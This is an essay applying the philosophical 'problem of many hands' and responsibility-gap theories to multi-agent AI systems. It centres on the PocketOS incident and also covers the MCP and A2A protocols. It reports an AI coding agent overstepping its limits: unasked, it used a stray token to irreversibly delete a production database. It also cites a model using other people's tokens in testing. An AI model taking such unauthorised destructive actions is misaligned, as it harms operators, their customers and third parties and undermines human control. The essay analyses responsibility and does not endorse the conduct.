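# The Problem of Many Hands in Failures of Multi-Agent AI Systems

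## Who takes part when AI agents act, and what responsibility can mean

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision. It can write and run code, send messages, buy goods or change the records in a database. Often one firm trains the model, another builds the software that turns it into an agent, others own the services the agent calls, and a customer uses the agent. When the agent causes harm, several of these parties have usually contributed, and each can blame the others. Philosophers call this a problem of many hands if it is reasonable to hold the group responsible for the outcome but not to hold any individual member responsible. Whether AI agents create that problem depends on who the parties are, what each of them can do and see, and which sense of "responsible" is meant.

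### The parties in a chain

When a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, the request goes first to the orchestrator, the software (sometimes itself an agent) that splits up a task and hands the parts to other agents or tools. The orchestrator sends the model a text containing standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and a list of the available tools. The model, which was trained by a company called the model developer, replies with text, part of which names a tool and its inputs, for instance a payment of 900 euros to a certain supplier. The orchestrator runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

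The tool provider is the party whose service or interface an agent calls in order to act, in this case the bank that moves the money. The bookkeeper's employer is the operator (the "deployer" in EU law) because it put the agent to work and granted its permissions. The bookkeeper is the user. A supplier who never gets the money is an affected third party and may not know that an agent was involved.

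These parties control and see quite different things. The division below is typical, though one company can hold several roles.

| Party | Controls | Sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, and the terms on which others may use it | Its own test results, and the text passing through its servers so far as its terms let it look |
| Orchestrator's maker | The standing instructions, the tools within the model's reach, the steps that need a human's approval | The requests, the model's output and the results of calls |
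| Tool provider | What a call can do, which credentials permit it, whether anyone can undo it | The call and the credential, but seldom the reason for the call |
| Operator | The agent's permissions and the systems it runs on | Its own systems and whatever logs the other companies provide |
| User | The request, and any approvals the software asks for | The agent's replies |
| Affected third party | Usually nothing | Often only the harm |

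The model developer has the most influence over how the model tends to behave but knows almost nothing about this particular bank account. The operator knows the account well but has little influence over the model's tendencies. The EU's AI Act divides its duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen existing information gaps between those roles.

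### How agents from different companies reach one another

Connecting one company's agent to another's used to take custom code for each pairing. Writing that code was expensive, but it meant that engineers on both sides knew about the connection. Two open standards now replace much of that code and let software make the connection during a task.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools. The tool provider runs a "server" that offers a set of functions, and the agent's software, which the protocol calls the "host", presents those functions to the model. MCP has spread quickly: Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of its developer kits at over 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year, and counted more than 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's own Claude products. (Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated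 builds fetch the same package again and again, but the direction is clear.)

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification limits what a server can see, which matters a great deal for responsibility. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. It receives only the context it needs, and the full history stays with the host. The host is therefore the only party that sees all the servers, as modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Architecture* explains, and it may refuse a server's request for more context. There are good privacy and security reasons for this, since a bank, for example, has no business reading a customer's other correspondence. But it also means that a tool provider may receive an instruction that looks ordinary and have no way to tell that it makes no sense for the task.

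Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), over 150 organisations back it. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then read the card and delegate a task to it without a human arranging the handover. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, to agents inside other companies' apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping, so that a buyer's agent can deal with a merchant's agent from product search to order. The newest version adds cryptographically signed cards, which let an agent check whose agent it is dealing with.

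An operator can know whose agent it is dealing with without knowing how that agent works. The A2A specification describes participating agents as potentially opaque and lets them cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), the calling agent receives a card, a task identifier and progress reports. If the agent it calls passes part of the work to a third, the calling agent's operator may never learn of it. So an operator can start a task without knowing which companies will take part, and may struggle to find out afterwards.

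### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 involved a much simpler chain of four companies, none of them hidden, but the question of who was responsible still quickly became complicated.

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider. Its programmers used Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, which was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. In the terms above, Anthropic was the model developer, Cursor the orchestrator, Railway the tool provider and PocketOS the operator. The rental firms and their customers were the affected third parties.

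Most of what the public knows comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long and angry post on X by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. Crane posted it on Saturday 25 April and said the deletion happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Anysphere* page has the same date.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in "staging", a copy of the system where programmers test changes before they reach the live, or "production", system. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company did not know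 it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the data. In its reply, which he calls a confession, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, which may or may not match whatever led to the action, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. The rule quoted in the reply also doesn't quite fit the incident. It forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on the system that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume breaks the spirit of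 that rule, but the rule was written to prevent a different kind of accident.

Railway confirmed the main parts of Crane's account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab published the same command that Crane had, and agreed that the agent had found the token on the user's machine, that the token carried the widest access Railway offers and that the deletion took effect at once. Crane is the main source for the staging task, the credential mismatch and the wording of PocketOS's own safety rules.

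The damage was real but temporary. Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the weekend helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company kept billing them.

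PocketOS's service was down for up to 30 hours, and its recent records were missing for two or three days. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a "30-hour outage" in a summary that the OECD marks as AI-generated. That figure probably comes from Crane's phrase "30+ hours", which was how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS was already running again on the old backup, with large gaps in its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces an update from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered the missing data, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

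Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has asked for backups. The agent's command had also deleted the records that pointed to the backups, so they looked unavailable in Railway's interface. He does not say outright that Railway used the disaster backups to restore PocketOS's data, but that is the natural reading.

### What the four companies did, and what they said

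PocketOS left a powerful credential where an agent could find it. It also relied on backups stored in the same volume as the data, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane admitted the first mistake in a reply to a critic, which PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reprinted: "We owned our mistake", he wrote, referring to "having a production key on our computer". He still held the others responsible, and compared himself to a driver who pays for airbags and finds after a crash that the car never had any. In his post, he describes the written safety rules PocketOS gave the agent but does not say whether it had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, which would be useful to know.

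A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but Railway had built no such delay into its API, the interface for software. Abdelwahab had already described, in an earlier engineering post, deletion code that waits by default but deletes immediately if certain fields are missing from the request. The agent's command contained only the volume's identifier, so it may have triggered an immediate deletion in this way, though Abdelwahab does not make the connection himself.

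Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane wrote that they cannot, and that every one is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a single workspace or project did exist, but admitted that the creation process did not make this choice obvious. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit *where* a program can act but do little to restrict *what* it can do there. If PocketOS was managing the domains of its live service, a token confined to that project might still have let the program delete the production volume.

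Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It has promised to review how customers choose tokens.

Cursor supplied the software that turned the model's output into a command and sent it. According to Crane, Cursor advertised guardrails that can stop destructive actions on production systems, and published advice stressing human approval for privileged operations. Neither stopped the command. Crane adds that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in "Plan Mode", which is meant to limit the agent to reading, after an agent deleted files despite instructions to halt. Only the company could say what happened inside Cursor on 24 April, and whether any check ran.

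Anthropic trained the model and had seen it do similar things. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing dated February 2026, Anthropic described two cases. In one, the model needed to log in to the code-hosting site GitHub, searched an internal system, found an access token that it had identified as belonging to another user, and used it. In the other, it found a token for the chat service Slack and used it to post from its user's account. Anthropic wrote more generally of occasional "reckless measures to complete tasks". The system card also reports that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor in a new set of over a hundred coding scenarios, some involving the deletion of data volumes. So Anthropic knew that the model sometimes used stray tokens, and published this where Cursor and PocketOS could read it, but its tests of destructive actions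 pointed to improvement.

After the incident, Railway gave a long explanation, and Crane gave an even longer one. When Tom's Hardware reported on the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

People who argue about a case like this often talk past one another because "responsibility" covers several relations between a party and a harm. One is simple causation. Another is backward-looking responsibility for what has happened, which can take the form of blame, a duty to answer or a duty to pay. A third is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to see to it that something does or does not happen. In the PocketOS case, which company is responsible depends on which of these is meant.

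The usual test of whether a factor caused a harm is whether the harm would still have happened without it. The rental firms would have opened on Saturday with their records intact if any one of these had been missing: the model's choice of command, Cursor's execution of it, the token in the file, the token's broad access, or the instant deletion. By this test, all four companies helped cause the harm, but so did many things no one would complain about, such as PocketOS's decision to write software for rental firms at all. The test therefore produces a long list of candidates for responsibility.

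On the ordinary understanding, a party deserves blame if it did something wrong, could have acted otherwise, and knew or should have known what might follow. PocketOS left the token accessible but says it did not know what the token could do. Railway knew, at least as an organisation, that its API lacked a safeguard its dashboard had, although Cooper's first reaction suggests he had only just found out. Anthropic knew of a tendency in the model but knew nothing about PocketOS's files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) noted that Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. Some readers who commented on the article mainly blamed PocketOS, because they thought a company is responsible for its own systems and backups.

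On the public evidence, the case for blaming Railway and PocketOS looks stronger than the case for blaming Cursor and Anthropic. But much of that evidence exists because Railway and PocketOS described their own mistakes, and critics have less evidence against companies that keep quiet.

That is one reason to treat answerability separately. A person or company is answerable for a harm when others can demand that they explain and justify their part in it, whether or not they are to blame. Cursor may have a good explanation. Perhaps PocketOS had switched off the approval step, or the guardrails covered only certain kinds of command. Anthropic might argue that a model developer cannot guard every password on every customer's disk. These would be defences against blame, but a company has to offer its defence before anyone can weigh it. Responsibility in this sense applies most strongly to the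 two companies that had made no statement. Crane was also answerable, to the rental firms, and seems to have spent most of a weekend answering them.

Liability is a duty to pay for a loss, and either liability or blame can exist without the other. The rental firms bought their service from PocketOS, so it is the obvious company for them to seek compensation from, even if they fully accept Crane's complaint about Railway. Whether PocketOS could then recover the money from Railway, Cursor or Anthropic would depend on its contracts with them and on the law of negligence and defective products. Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel. The AI Incident Database reflects PocketOS's awkward position by listing it both as a deployer of the system and as one of the parties the system harmed.

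The forward-looking duty falls on whoever can prevent the next accident, who may not be whoever deserves blame for the last one. Crane's own proposals support this, since most of them are work for Railway and companies like it. He wanted confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, and backups stored away from the data. He also argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the services that agents call have to do the enforcement. When Railway added the 48-hour delay, it protected all its customers at once, including those whose agents run on other models and other software. It would have been sensible to ask Railway for this even if PocketOS had been entirely at fault. Anthropic can have an even wider effect in one respect, because a model that left stray tokens alone would be safer with every tool provider. PocketOS can do much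 less for anybody else, but it can keep a recent copy of its own data with a second company, which nobody further up the chain is likely to do for it.

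## The problem of many hands, defined and tested

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. He argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to blame any one of them when the policy goes wrong. Philosophers writing about political morality had tended to picture a leader who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone. Thompson opens *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a reprint of the essay, by objecting that this picture leaves out how government works.

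Thompson rejects the two usual responses to the problem, which are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame everybody. He observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who "takes responsibility" for a disaster seldom suffers much, and the gesture often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. Blaming only the organisation makes its members all equally guilty or all equally innocent, so an engineer who warned her managers is judged the same as the managers who ignored her. Thompson is content for courts to fine organisations, but he objects to holding only the organisation responsible.

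Thompson's alternative is to judge people one at a time. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as she helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson thinks these ordinary standards apply to more cases in large organisations than most people suppose, provided that nobody accepts bad excuses. He goes through the common bad excuses in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017).

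"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an organisation, where one official can easily replace another. Thompson rejects this excuse because every replacement could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did. "I didn't know" excuses only people who neither avoided the knowledge nor were careless about getting it. An oil executive need not have foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure, but should have expected some crews to cut corners if they had strong reasons to finish fast. "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant. That narrows what a person is responsible for but doesn't remove all responsibility. For example, regulators who had to permit deep-water drilling could still have insisted on more spending on safety.

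Thompson concedes that the blame individuals deserve can fall short of the harm. After a financial crisis or a large oil spill, an investigator might find everyone who made a mistake, blame each in proportion, and still find that the total blame looks far too small for the damage.

### From officials to software

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, partly because most software is the work of teams and companies rather than one programmer. This problem of many hands was one of four barriers to accountability she described, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) restate them all. The second is that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, and so as nobody's fault. The third is that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. The fourth is what Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability", in which companies keep the rights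 to their software while disclaiming liability for the harm it does.

Only the barrier of many hands depends on the number of parties. A company that had built the model, the agent and the cloud service alone could still call a failure a bug, blame the model or point to its terms of use. When several companies are involved, the barriers reinforce one another, because if one company calls an error unavoidable, the next can say that it could do nothing about it. Language models also change the excuse about bugs. When a model picks the wrong command, there may be no faulty line of code to find, because the model tends to go wrong some fraction of the time.

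### What the definition requires

Thompson wrote that it is *difficult* to identify who is responsible, which leaves open whether there is anyone to identify. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and three co-authors gave a stricter definition in their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. As quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it says the problem arises when "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" and no individual in it can. People who use the phrase loosely tend to forget the condition about the collective. If an avalanche that nobody could have predicted destroys a village, no individual or group is to blame, so it is a misfortune and not a case of the problem of many hands.

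The book distinguishes several senses of responsibility and describes a version of the problem for each. For blame, philosophers in this tradition usually ask whether a party meets five conditions, at least to some extent. *Gone with the Wind*, an article about contamination from genetically modified crops, sets them out:

- capacity: the party is able to act responsibly, as a small child is not;
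- causality: something it did, or failed to do, contributed to the outcome;
- knowledge: it foresaw what might happen, or should have;
- freedom: nobody forced it, and it had some other option;
- wrongdoing: it did something that it ought not to have done.

*The Food Warden*, an article on synthetic biology, adopts van de Poel's account, in which wrongdoing can mean either breaking a definite rule or neglecting something it was one's job to look after. So blame depends partly on how people divided the work beforehand. If preventing an accident was nobody's job, it is hard to show that anyone did wrong by letting it happen.

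An example from TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a lesson for engineering students, illustrates how a group can meet conditions that its members fail. A researcher studies a new fire-resistant material. The director of the fire brigade hires a designer, who makes firefighters' clothing from the material, and a cleaner washes the clothes. The material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner dies.

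In the lesson's version, this case could be like the avalanche, because nothing suggests that the four people could have found out in time even by working together. Suppose instead that the researcher knew that alkaline substances turn the material into a poison, but thought it was going into wall panels. The designer knew that the clothes would need a weekly wash, but knew no chemistry. The director would gladly have paid for a safety test if anyone had proposed one. The cleaner had to use the brigade's washing powder, which was alkaline, as washing powders usually are.

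All four have the capacity to act responsibly, and all four contributed to the death, the cleaner by doing the laundry. But the researcher, the designer and the director each lacked a fact that would have revealed the danger. The cleaner didn't know of the danger either, and wasn't free to change powders. Each of them did the job as described, and no job description mentioned testing the material in the wash. So each fails the knowledge condition and probably the wrongdoing condition too.

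As a group, they meet the conditions of knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing, although no member meets all three. Between them, they had both facts needed to see the danger, and the money and authority to order a test. Suppliers of protective clothing also surely have a duty to the people who handle it to check that it is safe to wash. The group can meet all three conditions because it can combine its members' knowledge and options, while each member's excuse covers only that member.

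The word "combine" is hard to apply to people who have no connection to each other. If the researcher worked for a chemical company on another continent and had never heard of the fire brigade, it would be odd to say that "they" knew about the danger. Capacity, which seemed the easiest condition to meet, is then the one in doubt, since four strangers may have no way of deciding anything together. Van de Poel and his co-authors address this by distinguishing kinds of collective. Some are organised, like a company, and some act jointly for a shared purpose. Others are "occasional" collections, whose members have no shared aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid a harm. A chain of AI companies is at best an occasional collection, so it can suffer from the problem of many hands only if those companies could reasonably have been expected to organise themselves.

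### Nobody, somebody unknown, or everybody a little

Complaints that "nobody is responsible" can describe three different situations.

In the fire-brigade story as described above, no individual meets all the conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility void. The investigator already knows all the facts, so further investigation won't find a culprit. The useful response is to give somebody the missing duty, so that someone will be to blame if the same failure happens again.

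Often, though, somebody is to blame and outsiders cannot find out who. ISRF's *Professor Martin van Hees* describes the philosopher's project on this separate question, which takes responsibility as settled and examines what happens when evidence is too scarce or too expensive to identify who is responsible. Here investigation does help, and so does a good trace, a record of which agent did what and on whose instruction. A company that keeps poor records can make this situation look like a void.

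Everyone may also be at fault in a small way. Each person can be identified and deserves some blame, but the amounts seem trivial beside the harm, which is the remainder that troubled Thompson. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical literature, argues that this mismatch is what bothers people in most of the standard cases, even though philosophers discussing them often write that "no one" is responsible. A better trace would not reduce the mismatch much. Courts can make up some of the difference by ordering the parties to pay for the whole loss.

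### Testing the definition on a ferry

In March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry on its way from Belgium to England, capsized after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains in the fleet had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but the company's managers had refused.

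The philosopher Philip Pettit made the case famous in the literature on collective responsibility. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts punished nobody because they could not identify individuals who were "seriously enough at fault" (Pettit, quoted in Da Silva). In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit (2007) argues more generally that members of an organisation may have excuses that the organisation lacks.

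The part of the definition about the group fits the ferry well, because the company ran its ships badly and could have run them better. The part about individuals fits less well. A crewman who sleeps through his duty has done something wrong, and so, arguably, have managers who refuse a cheap warning light. The phrase "seriously enough" itself implies that there was some fault, though too little in proportion to the deaths. The ferry doesn't look like a void to me, because several people seem to have been somewhat to blame.

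The law made matters worse because English prosecutors at that time could convict a company of manslaughter only by proving the guilt of a senior individual, so they could not add up the faults of several people. The cases against the company and its directors collapsed. According to *Two Other Stories*, a chapter on the disaster, the collapse contributed to the reforms that led to a new corporate manslaughter law in 2007.

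### Testing it on PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's database does not meet the definition, because individual parties look blameworthy and it is doubtful that they form a group. The table treats each company as an individual. It omits the capacity for responsibility because all four have it.

| Party | Causality | Knowledge | Freedom | Wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup elsewhere | Says it did not know the token could delete data, but had access to a warning about the backups | Could have moved both | Yes, and admits the mistake over the token |
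| Railway | Deleted the data the moment the command arrived | Knew that people using its dashboard got a 48-hour delay and software did not | Could have added the delay, as it soon did | Probably |
| Cursor | Ran the command | Unknown to the public | Could probably have asked for approval first | Depends on PocketOS's settings and on what Cursor had promised |
| Anthropic | Trained the model that chose the command | Had published cases of the model using stray tokens | Could have trained it further, but could not inspect PocketOS's files | Open to dispute |

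On Thompson's view of ignorance, PocketOS's plea that it did not know what the token could do is fairly weak, since a company can be expected to find out what a credential for its live system allows. Anthropic's ignorance of this particular customer does not help it much either, because it knew about this kind of mistake. Its better defence is that it did nothing wrong, since it had tested for the behaviour and told others about it, and perhaps that was all it owed them.

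Railway and PocketOS each seem to meet every condition for some part of the harm. That is enough to show that this was not a problem of many hands as van de Poel and his co-authors define it. Cursor's row is unresolved because evidence is missing, but Cursor could supply it.

The result might change if one looked inside the companies. Railway's deletion code, token system and dashboard may each have had a different author, and its chief executive's first reaction was that the deletion shouldn't have been possible. Railway could easily be to blame even though no single employee is. A chain of agents can therefore have a problem of many hands inside one member, such as a company, even when it has none between members. A critic who blames Railway still hasn't established who within the company, if anyone, is responsible.

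### How common true voids are

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees think philosophers have been too hasty in announcing voids. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they call the conclusions of both Thompson and Pettit "too quick". Their account of responsibility has three conditions: a person must be a minimally autonomous agent, must have contributed causally to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable chance to avoid contributing.

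Under one test of causation, an action contributed to an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. This test identifies contributors that the ordinary test misses, because the ordinary test counts an action as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose that three firms dump waste into a river, and that the waste from any two of them is enough to poison it but the waste from one is not. The river would still have been poisoned if any one firm had dumped nothing, so by the ordinary test none of them caused it. But the waste from firms A and B is sufficient, and A's is a necessary part of that pair, so A contributed. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

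Their avoidance condition also holds people to a strict standard. A person meets it if she had another reasonable option that would have made her less likely to contribute to the outcome, even if she could not have prevented it. Most people in most disasters had such an option, which is the main reason voids are rare on their account.

In Pettit's example, three members of an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety device. They will do it only if a majority agrees on each of three points: that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the cut is bearable. Each member doubts a different point, so each opposes the plan. But every point passes by two votes to one, and the pay cut goes through. In Pettit's view, no member is responsible for the decision. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have voted strategically, against her honest opinion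 on a point, to stop a result she thought wrong. *The problem of no hands*, by Duijf and Van De Putte, reports no consensus on whether it is fair to expect this of her.

Braham and van Hees expect to find fragmentation rather than voids, with different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, an economics department is choosing between Ben and Alice, who both work on voting theory, and Charlie, who works on economic statistics. The votes tie three ways, and the chair's vote for Ben decides the result. The member who backed Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a voting theorist but not for the hiring of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who backed Charlie. The chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

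Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, prove that this is hard to avoid. They call a decision procedure *complete* if it never produces a void, and *uniform* if everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features. Their theorem shows that a procedure with both properties must have a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. So when more than one party has real influence, some combination of choices will lead to a void or to fragmentation. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and it counts every feature of an outcome as relevant, including ones nobody would care about. Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation rather than voids.

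PocketOS fits this description quite well. Railway is responsible for the deletion being instant, PocketOS for the token being there to find, and Anthropic perhaps for the model's readiness to use it. Thompson makes a similar point when he says that investigators should describe outcomes narrowly. "Who skipped the usual precautions on this well?" often has a good answer even when "Who caused the oil spill?" has none. But somebody must then decide how much each feature matters, and Braham and van Hees warn that anyone who wants to avoid blame can contest that decision. The four companies could, for example, dispute whether the instant deletion was worse than the stray token.

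Their reassurance about voids concerns committees, whose members know the rules and know that they are deciding something together. Braham and van Hees say that their arguments are much less convincing elsewhere. In their example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends pick different ones. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for their missing each other. This void is harmless, but companies that connect their software without talking to each other can make the same kind of mistake.

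### When reasonable people guess wrong

Hein Duijf argues that whether a void exists depends on whether the parties are competing or cooperating. If each was entitled to look after its own interests, they were not a group in the relevant sense, and there is no collective responsibility for the individuals to fall short of. The outcome may then be a tragedy without there being a void. If they should have been cooperating and some looked after themselves instead, those members are to blame.

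Voids can appear even when everyone cooperates, if somebody acts on a belief that is justified but false. The belief may be about the world, as when a careful expert misjudges a candidate. It may also be about other members of the group. In Duijf's example, a footballer passes to the left while her teammate runs to the right. If they had no time to talk and no custom about which side to choose, neither is at fault for guessing wrong. A prior agreement or an established custom would remove the void, because whoever ignored it would be at fault.

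In a hypothetical version of the PocketOS incident, the maker of an agent lets deletion commands through because cloud companies normally delay them, and the cloud company deletes at once because agents normally ask for approval first. Both are trying to keep the customer's data safe, but each is reasonably mistaken about what the other does.

Such beliefs may be harder for companies to justify than for footballers, who have a second to decide, because companies can read each other's documentation or send an email. A false belief also becomes harder to justify once it has caused a well-publicised accident. After April 2026, for example, no maker of coding agents could reasonably assume that every cloud service delays deletions. Voids of this kind should therefore be most common where the combination is new and the parties could not have consulted one another. Standards such as Agent2Agent,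 which connect agents in the middle of a task, make both conditions more likely.

### When no one is in charge of all the hands

Thompson's officials worked for one government, and the ferry's crew worked for one company. Somebody above them could have ordered better checks, and after the disaster there was an organisation to investigate. Separate companies have no common superior to order such checks or to be blamed, rightly or wrongly, and often no organisation includes them all.

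Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) examine this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin has summarised. In the 1990s many people might have built a program, but a customer usually got one product from one supplier. AI services now often pass data between systems that different companies continue to own and run. For example, one company's camera sends pictures to another company's face-recognition service, which sends its result to a third company's alarm system. The route can change with every request, so the companies that might be responsible for a failure can change too. A fault in one service spreads automatically to the others, and the companies further down may first hear about it from their own customers.

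Each company can see only a short way along the chain, a limit that the three researchers call the "accountability horizon". The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee all the ways others will use it, and the companies that do see how it is used often cannot change how it works. Two of the five conditions, knowledge of a problem and the freedom to fix it, may therefore be met by different companies. A manager could bring the two together inside one company, but separate companies need a contract to do so. The larger companies write these contracts, typically on standard terms that disclaim responsibility for what happens when others use their services.

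Although unequal power makes responsibility harder to assign, it also leaves the largest providers with fewer excuses. Cobbe, Veale and Singh also observe that a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, appear in many chains and at several points in the same one. These companies can see more and do more than their customers. The researchers conclude that some parties bear no responsibility for an outcome and that the rest bear unequal amounts for different parts of it, which is another instance of fragmentation. Gilbert + Tobin find the description persuasive but point out that it includes no method for working out the shares, and that negotiating a separate contract for every link would be very difficult in chains that change so fast.

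The same problem arises with automated cars. One proposal for machines that cause harm is to hold a superior responsible, as under the military idea of command responsibility. De Jong (2020) objects in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that loose networks with no clear hierarchy often develop the cars, so it is hard to say in advance who the commander would be.

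### Assigning the duty beforehand

Thompson proposes to cover the responsibility that individual blame leaves out by changing what people are responsible for. He thinks organisations should appoint specific people to oversee how the organisation is designed, and to fix weaknesses or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect the task and a disaster follows, everyone will know whom to blame, even though many people contributed to the disaster. In the fire-brigade story, someone's job would have been to ask what happens to new materials in the wash. Thompson admits that it is ironic to address a problem of too many people by adding more.

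An overseer must be independent, so as not to act under pressure, and must also know the organisation well. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the people who know an organisation best have usually worked in it for years and have friends there.

Past failures still need close examination, and Thompson thinks it should name individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals and described a "failure of imagination" instead. Thompson's objection is practical, since someone redesigning the agencies can't tell which jobs to change without knowing who failed to pass on which information and whether they could have done so.

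Among the cases Thompson discusses, the closest to a chain of AI companies is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Several companies were involved, and four years later investigations and lawsuits had still not fully settled which of them was responsible for what. President Obama's commission, which included experts and was independent of all the companies, did trace the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes.

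Some of this applies easily to agents. Railway could put one named person in charge of what its tokens allow, and Cursor could do the same for the commands that need approval, but neither company can appoint someone to watch how tokens and approvals work together. Van de Poel and his co-authors suggest that the parties could agree on a fair procedure for dividing up such duties. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different ideas of fairness would agree on one, and companies with money at stake seem even less likely to. The remaining option is an overseer outside the chain, with access to several companies' records and no reason to favour any of them. A president can set up such a body after an enormous oil spill, but nobody would convene a commission over a weekend of lost car-rental bookings, so for most agent failures the overseer would have to be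 in place already.

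## Whether machine autonomy leaves a responsibility gap

In a problem of many hands, people escape blame because of how they divided up work and information. Someone who builds or uses an AI agent can instead offer the excuse that the machine did something no person chose or could have predicted. If that excuse is good and the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is responsible for the harm. This is called a responsibility gap, a term from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

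### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer says what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and an operator who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his own house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

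Nobody is responsible for some accidents, such as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Society absorbs the cost of such accidents through taxes or insurance. Matthias worries that machines that learn will make them common in situations where people expect somebody to be responsible.

He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can adjust its own walk. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. Nobody at Sony programmed it to gallop, and all the parents did was switch it on. The argument behind the example has three premises and a conclusion:

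1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack that control, because they cannot predict what it will do.
3. The machine itself is not responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

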